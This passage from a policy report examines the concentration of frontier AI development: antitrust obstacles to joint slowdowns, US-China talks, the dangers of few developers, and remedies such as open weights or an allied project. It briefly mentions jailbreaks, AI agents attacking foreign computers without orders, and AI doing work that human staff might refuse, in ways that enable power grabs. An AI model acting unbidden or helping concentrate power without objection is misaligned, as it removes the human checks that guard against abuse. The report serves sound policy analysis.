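Competitors can use figures like those in the exchange to judge how close they are to one another. This knowledge can help developers check compliance if the figures support an agreed limit. The race model suggests that, without such a limit, it could also encourage the company in second place to take more risks, depending on how hostile the competition is and how much precautions slow a developer down.

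### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally lets a company decide on its own to produce less, but forbids competitors from agreeing to do so. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that develops Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

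In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the executives' public replies to Amodei as part of an illegal agreement. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories asked for government support for slowing automated AI development. The plaintiffs believe slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

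The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show one, and praising the same essay isn't obviously a promise to do anything. If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety.

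Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least issue a narrow waiver for some of them. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to start. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

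The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the chamber's question also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a useful precedent in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Similar guidance could reassure developers that they may exchange test methods and incident reports. It would offer less reassurance about a joint pause, which directly restricts what the companies make.

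Having few developers makes it easier to reach a safety agreement and notice when someone breaks it, but it is a disadvantage under competition law. Competition authorities worry most about collusion when there are few sellers, for the same reasons. Anthropic avoided this legal problem by delaying its training run alone, but a company that acts alone has no assurance that others will follow.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company start by publishing who can stop a model's training or release, who is responsible for each important decision, and how long the company spends building compared with checking. It can do this without its rivals' consent, and without slowing down or falling behind them. Disclosure doesn't stop anyone, so they would later add contracts that give an outside supervisor the power to halt work, and then laws.

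### Developers outside the agreements

American companies could reach a perfect agreement and still not control the pace of AI development for long. Chinese developers were probably six to nine months behind in late 2026. If the American leaders stopped improving their models and the Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the gap would close in that time. If the leaders slowed to half speed, closing the gap would take 12 to 18 months.

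That simple calculation probably overstates how quickly the gap would close. Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods, so they would have less to copy if the frontier advanced more slowly. Export controls also limit their access to chips. The result still matters because Amodei hoped in his first essay that pacing might gain a year or two, which is longer than the current lead.

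DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign the Chinese commitments. Foreign competitors have few ways to check whether the two companies keep those commitments, although anyone can test the models whose weights they release.

Getting more developers to sign a safety agreement would not fully solve the problem of open weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The agreement would have to cover the decision to release, and it would fail if even one capable developer refused to join.

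The list of developers also changes faster than agreements do. When the Seoul signatories met, neither Xiaomi nor Meituan had released a prominent large model. Inflection AI signed after losing most of its staff to Microsoft, and 01.AI later stopped training very large models. An agreement that applied above a certain level of capability or compute would adapt better than one that named specific companies, but somebody would have to notice when a new developer reached that level and persuade it to take part.

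### Talks between the American and Chinese governments

Only the US and Chinese governments can bring nearly all the leading developers under compatible limits. They held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would serve American security by giving the US government a better view of Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. The Chinese government presumably hopes to learn similar things about American AI, so both sides have reason to talk but also to be guarded.

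On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

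Xi then visited Washington for a two-day summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The governments did announce an official AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires a government to report one.

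The next exchange was planned for November. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced that the dialogue had begun.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other without anyone ordering it, but it would not limit what either country builds. A slowdown like the one Lifland wants would require each government to verify the other's compliance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Inspectors of an AI agreement could similarly count the chips in a large data centre, but they would also have to find out whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers, without learning how either country's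 best models work.

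## What are the dangers of concentration, and what could reduce them?

Having few frontier developers creates four main dangers. A few people could gain unchecked power, developers could shape the rules meant to restrain them, many services could fail at the same time, and countries could lose access to models because of a foreign government's decision. Countries did lose access in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. The evidence for the other dangers is weaker, and the fear of a power grab rests mainly on argument. Measures against one danger can make another worse.

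### Unchecked political or economic power

Someone who wants to seize power, or abuse power they already have, normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and engineers can resign. Advanced AI could do much of these people's work without objecting.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. Without oversight, members of the group could use the model for their own ends. Power could also shift without anyone planning it, if a government came to depend on one company's AI for critical strategic work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that leaders in office could use automated armed forces to stay in power. It also suggests that a company or country with a temporary economic lead could make that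 lead permanent, for example by filing patents on an enormous scale.

Nothing like this has happened. But employees can check a company's leaders, as they did in 2023 when their revolt restored Sam Altman at OpenAI. That check could disappear if AI did most of the research, because employees would have much less power over a board or a chief executive.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Those who assessed "power centralization" gave it an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval 12–25%), or 11% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

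The 18% covers more than the risk of a coup. The category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic. The experts rated only risks in their own field, and people who study a danger may be inclined to think it likely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone predicting a catastrophe also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Those means look fairly strong against companies at present. Competitors have models nearly as good, and the US government got Anthropic to switch off its best models within about a day.

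That is less reassuring about governments, which already have armies and police. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Segal regards this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies, made while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. A developer's refusal can restrain a government only if the developer can withstand the consequences.

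### Developers shaping their own rules

Developers understand their models better than regulators do, so officials often depend on them for facts. Segal warns that companies could also limit what governments can later require by setting technical and safety standards first. Mancur Olson's argument about small groups applies here, because a few large developers can easily agree on what to ask for, and each gains enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbying.

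In 2023, for example, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament later approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is hard to know how much difference OpenAI made.

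A newer attempt followed the American order of June 2026. Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them. Bove reports that Anthropic hopes this will become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry". Anthropic's dispute with the government had been about how serious one jailbreak was. Under the proposal, Anthropic would help write the scale for settling such disputes, together with three companies that resell Claude, two of which own large stakes in Anthropic.

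The proposal still has merit. Software companies already use a common scale for rating security flaws, and officials need some technical standard to avoid arbitrary decisions. The danger is smaller if independent researchers help write the scale and a regulator can change it.

Developers also disagree with one another, which limits their influence. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 while much of the industry opposed it, and Meta refused to sign the EU code that most of its American competitors accepted. Legislators weakened the California and New York laws before they took effect, but industry pressure is only one possible reason. Segal's broader warning that company standards could prevent governments from regulating at all is still a prediction.

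### Many services failing together

Thousands of businesses build products on a handful of models, so a problem with one model can affect the customers of every business that uses it. The model can become unavailable, or someone can discover a jailbreak that works in every product built on it. A model can also make the same mistake wherever it is used, so if several employers screen applicants with it, they may all wrongly reject the same person.

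The closest case so far is again from June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 without notice after releasing it to hundreds of millions of people. It did so because of a government order, not a fault, and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working. A worse failure occurred in ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No comparable failure of an AI model is well documented.

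Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

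Suppose a bank uses a model that misjudges 5% of loan applications and checks its decisions with a second, equally accurate model. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong about one application in 400. If the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both are wrong about one application in 40, and the check catches far fewer mistakes than the bank expects.

Concentration does make repairs easier. When a company fixes a model that runs on its own machines, every product built on it can benefit at once. Anthropic relies partly on this control. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, so the company also monitors use to detect and stop attacks quickly. Nobody can monitor thousands of downloaded copies in this way.

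### Losing access by a foreign decision

An order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

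The Trump administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, and that the jailbreak it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's own account, and the government has not published its evidence.

The order applied equally to US allies, including Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

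In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, according to DW, which cites a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listing this as one of the conditions. Bove adds that Anthropic will give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

The best argument against worrying too much about such orders is that they hurt the United States. Foreign customers who can't rely on American models will look elsewhere, and The News International reports that French and German intelligence agencies have turned to European companies. American developers therefore have a strong reason to oppose another order. But the government issued this one anyway, and a 19-day interruption would do more damage in an economy that depended more heavily on AI. The columnist Ross Douthat argues in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The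 Straits Times, 2026) that this kind of conflict will recur if models used throughout the world economy are made and regulated in America.

Companies could cut countries off too. Segal thinks they might do this to a weaker state during a dispute over tax or content moderation. No prominent case involves an AI model, but Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. China's proposed export controls could give its government similar power over access to new Chinese models.

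### The case for more developers and open weights

Some remedies would spread AI development among more companies, universities and governments, and encourage them to publish their models' weights. Publishing weights is the most direct protection against losing access, because no foreign order can disable a model that people already run on their own machines. It also reduces the advantage of a small group with a secret model, if outsiders have one only a few months behind.

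Dispersal makes other problems worse. In most versions of the race model, developers are less cautious when they have more competitors. Open weights also give criminals a model whose safeguards they can remove. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralisation and 17% for competition between developers. The three intervals overlap widely, so the survey can't establish whether dispersal would remove more danger than it adds.

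When companies that rely on the same closed model switch to many different models, a single fault does less harm. But if they all switch to the same free model, they still share its flaws, and each company has to install any correction itself.

Having more developers could even help a government that wants to misuse AI. When Anthropic refused to support surveillance and autonomous warfare, the Defense Department could look for another supplier. Each additional capable developer makes it more likely that one will agree to such uses.

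### The case for an allied partnership

Another proposal would bring frontier training into one large public project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers four institutions for governing AI, the most ambitious of which is a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and allies helped fund in return for different levels of access.

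Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the largest companies and states. By 2030 a single run could take 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He ranks three ways of organising such work from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Desired property | Private companies | One national project | Allied partnership |
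|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The partnership does well mainly because several governments would watch one another. Belfield contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without public debate and kept even the vice-president uninformed. Allies and investors would want risk assessments before they contributed, so one leader would find it harder to order a dangerous training run in secret. Rival states would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. If the partnership also had a clear lead, it could spend more time on safety.

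These ranks are Belfield's judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. The partnership ranks last on feasibility. That is one of the table's seven rows, but it deserves more than a seventh of the weight, because a project that never starts has none of the other benefits.

### The case against centralising development

Putting frontier development in one place increases the danger of unchecked power if the members can't restrain their leader. Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the final decisions, while allies would be entitled only to information and consultation. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. Allies could complain or withdraw, but the order of June 2026 suggests that complaints may have little effect, and a country that withdrew would leave behind the computers it had helped to buy.

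The danger of developers shaping their own rules would change form, because the government would be regulating a project it also ran. Shared failures would become more likely, since more services would depend on one family of models. Countries outside the partnership would have fewer alternatives if it refused them access.

Events have also weakened two of Belfield's reasons. He thought a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one cluster would be risking its future, so governments might need to share the cost. By October 2026, Anthropic alone had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing over several years without such an arrangement. He also counted on a clear lead over China, but a lead of six to nine months would leave an allied project little time for extra caution.

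Belfield's other institutions would leave the developers separate and supervise them more closely. An International AI Agency would check that countries regulate frontier training properly, and countries that didn't would be unable to import advanced chips. Engineers could also design chips so that a large training run starts only after several parties approve it. Each party would then have a veto, which would make it harder for one company or leader to act alone.

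A related design would make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed permission. It would discourage smuggling, but whoever issued the permissions could switch off data centres in other countries. A government worried about losing access to foreign models would then also have to worry about losing the use of its own computers.

The table gives the likely effect of each remedy on the four dangers.

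| Danger | More developers and open weights | One allied project |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked power | Lower, though a government can more easily find a willing supplier | Lower only if allies can really block decisions; otherwise higher |
| Developers shaping rules | Probably lower, because more companies have competing interests | A government regulates its own project |
| Shared failures | Lower if customers spread out; higher for flaws in a popular open model | Higher |
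| Loss of access | Much lower for models people have downloaded | Lower for members with firm guarantees; higher for everyone else |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold decision-makers to account. Outside auditors, courts and legal limits on government use are therefore a good place to begin, because they would help under either arrangement.

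### What middle powers can do

A middle power can't choose how concentrated the frontier is, but it has several ways to reduce its dependence on foreign developers.

**Countries could build a national model.** South Korea has gone furthest, with its model competition and planned frontier project. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up, especially if AI speeds up its own development. A national model can still be useful without matching the leaders, because a hospital or intelligence agency that suddenly loses access to its foreign model would probably prefer one that is a year behind to none.

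Countries could pool their resources. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, or €14–20 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026. Belfield suggests that a group without the United States could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a second-best option, useful partly as a threat that might persuade the United States to include its allies. The threat is not very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

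**Countries can bargain with scarce inputs.** After the June order, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to use its position in the chip supply chain as well as build its own model. American developers can hardly do without South Korean memory chips, but withholding them would also hurt Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korea would do better to offer reliable supply in return for guaranteed access to models. Chan and Tang report that Kazakhstan, which has minerals and cheap electricity, agreed in 2026 to a data-centre project that involves Nvidia and could bring in as much as $10 billion. The project provides money and computers, but doesn't by itself give Kazakhstan any right to use American models.

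**Securing access by contract.** An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the June interruption, because the company had to obey the order. A contract gives more protection if it places a copy of the model on machines in the customer's country, or if the American government is also a party. Developers may refuse to provide copies of their best models for fear of theft. A cheaper precaution is to keep a second supplier from another country, though the customer must then test and maintain two systems.

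Britain and Germany have large economies but no powerful frontier models of their own. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Chan and Tang interviewed, think alignment with the United States may be vital to such countries' access to data centres and chips. These countries' use of advanced AI then "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

### Joining an American or Chinese bloc

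The American bloc is Pax Silica, a supply-chain group formed in December 2025 that admits only countries the United States trusts. China answered in July 2026 with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. According to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), the organization is open to almost any country willing to sign and promises money for infrastructure and a part in setting rules.

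The American bloc offers better chips and models, while the Chinese bloc offers cheaper, open models that members can run themselves. China also lends and gives money. According to the research group AidData, cited by Chan and Tang, China has supported projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, with Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana among the largest recipients.

Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan's AI minister joined Pax Silica in Washington in June and signed the Chinese group's founding agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Indonesia, a leading source of nickel, has joined the Chinese group but wants to work with both sides. Singapore, where Anthropic is setting up an office, is considering joining the Chinese group. Saudi Arabia's Humain is buying Nvidia chips, but in September it introduced a platform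 built on a Chinese open model. Japan is firmly aligned with the United States, but the Kyoto professor Takahiro Tsuchiya expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for low-risk work.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such places "swing countries" and thinks the rivalry gives them some power, particularly over China, which has fewer established allies. That power may not last. The US State Department has said that a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence". It is not yet clear whether the department will apply this to Kazakhstan.

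García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can divide the hardware supply into blocs but can't fully divide software, because it crosses borders too easily. This favours Humain's combination of American chips and Chinese model weights. But Humain needs American export licences for its chips, which already carry security conditions. The United States could add a condition about which models the chips may run, although it would then have to check which models a Saudi data centre was running.
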